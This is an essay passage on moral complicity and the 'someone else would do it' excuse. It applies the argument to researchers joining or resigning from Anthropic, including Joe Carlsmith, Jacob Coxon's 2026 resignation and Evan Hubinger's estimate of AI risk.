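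Lepora and Goodin accepted much of this. They held that complicity counts against an act but does not always make it wrong. They discussed the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where people who had organised the killing held power and diverted some of the aid. MSF's French section left that year because it did not want to keep strengthening those people. Other aid workers stayed because the refugees needed food and medicine. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed could be complicit to some degree and still have been right to stay.

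The same approach can explain the case of Oskar Schindler, which MacAskill uses to test the view that it is immoral to work for an immoral organisation. Schindler made munitions for the Nazis, but he deliberately ran his factories inefficiently and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He contributed something to the German war effort without sharing its purpose, and the lives he saved easily justified that contribution.

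Concern for victims can also count against the excuse that someone else would do the work. Suppose a prison employs a torturer, and ten other men would gladly take his job. If being replaceable excused him, his victims would have no complaint against him, only because other men were also willing to torture them. Holding him responsible serves his victims, whether or not it affects his conscience.

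Glover and Kutz still disagree about the case where the replacement would do exactly the same work, nobody would notice a refusal, and George's family needs the money. Glover would let George accept, and Kutz would hold him accountable for what the laboratory did. Few real jobs fit this description. The person deciding is also usually the one who would get the salary, which is a reason to be suspicious of a calculation that favours accepting.

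### Joining and leaving Anthropic

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Speaking only for himself, he explained the move in an essay and gave his views on safety-minded people working at frontier companies. According to a summary posted online, he tentatively thought that working inside such a company might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety. He still considered the danger to humanity substantial and supported restraint in making AI more capable. He wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares lose value, but he recognised that money might still distort his judgment.

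Carlsmith's reason for joining depended on doing the job well, whereas the colleague wanted George to work slowly. Applying MacAskill's subtraction would require knowing who else would have shaped Claude's character and how the result would have differed, which outsiders can't easily judge. Kutz's question about participation would remain even if Carlsmith were much better than the next candidate. A well-designed character may make Claude safer, but it also makes Claude a better product, and sales help pay for the development that worries Carlsmith.

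Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post that had more than 150 million views when Fortune (2026) reported on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners".

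He also criticised the excuse that somebody else would do the work. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He told Axios there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some AI researchers are making the same mistake as Joliot's group, who thought many other laboratories were about to count the neutrons.

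Anthropic could probably fill Coxon's post, perhaps with somebody from another developer. He left the industry rather than taking his work to a competitor. How much his departure slowed the field depends, as in George's case, on who entered it at the end of the chain of replacements. One resignation also puts less pressure on an employer than the thousands of signatures Google's staff collected against Project Maven.

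Coxon probably had more effect by influencing public debate than by withdrawing his labour. Glover had expected people who refuse to be more convincing critics, and Coxon made a similar point about his shares, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation, but there is no public evidence that the resignation prompted it.

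Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. NDTV quotes him as saying the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic, though trying its best, did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he did not resign.

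Their jobs may partly explain the difference between the two men. Coxon's research helped make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the danger he described. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose work meant to reduce that danger. But Coxon also argued, according to The Next Web, that private companies should not decide on their own to develop AI this powerful. That objection applies to safety researchers too, even if Anthropic were more careful than any company that might replace it.
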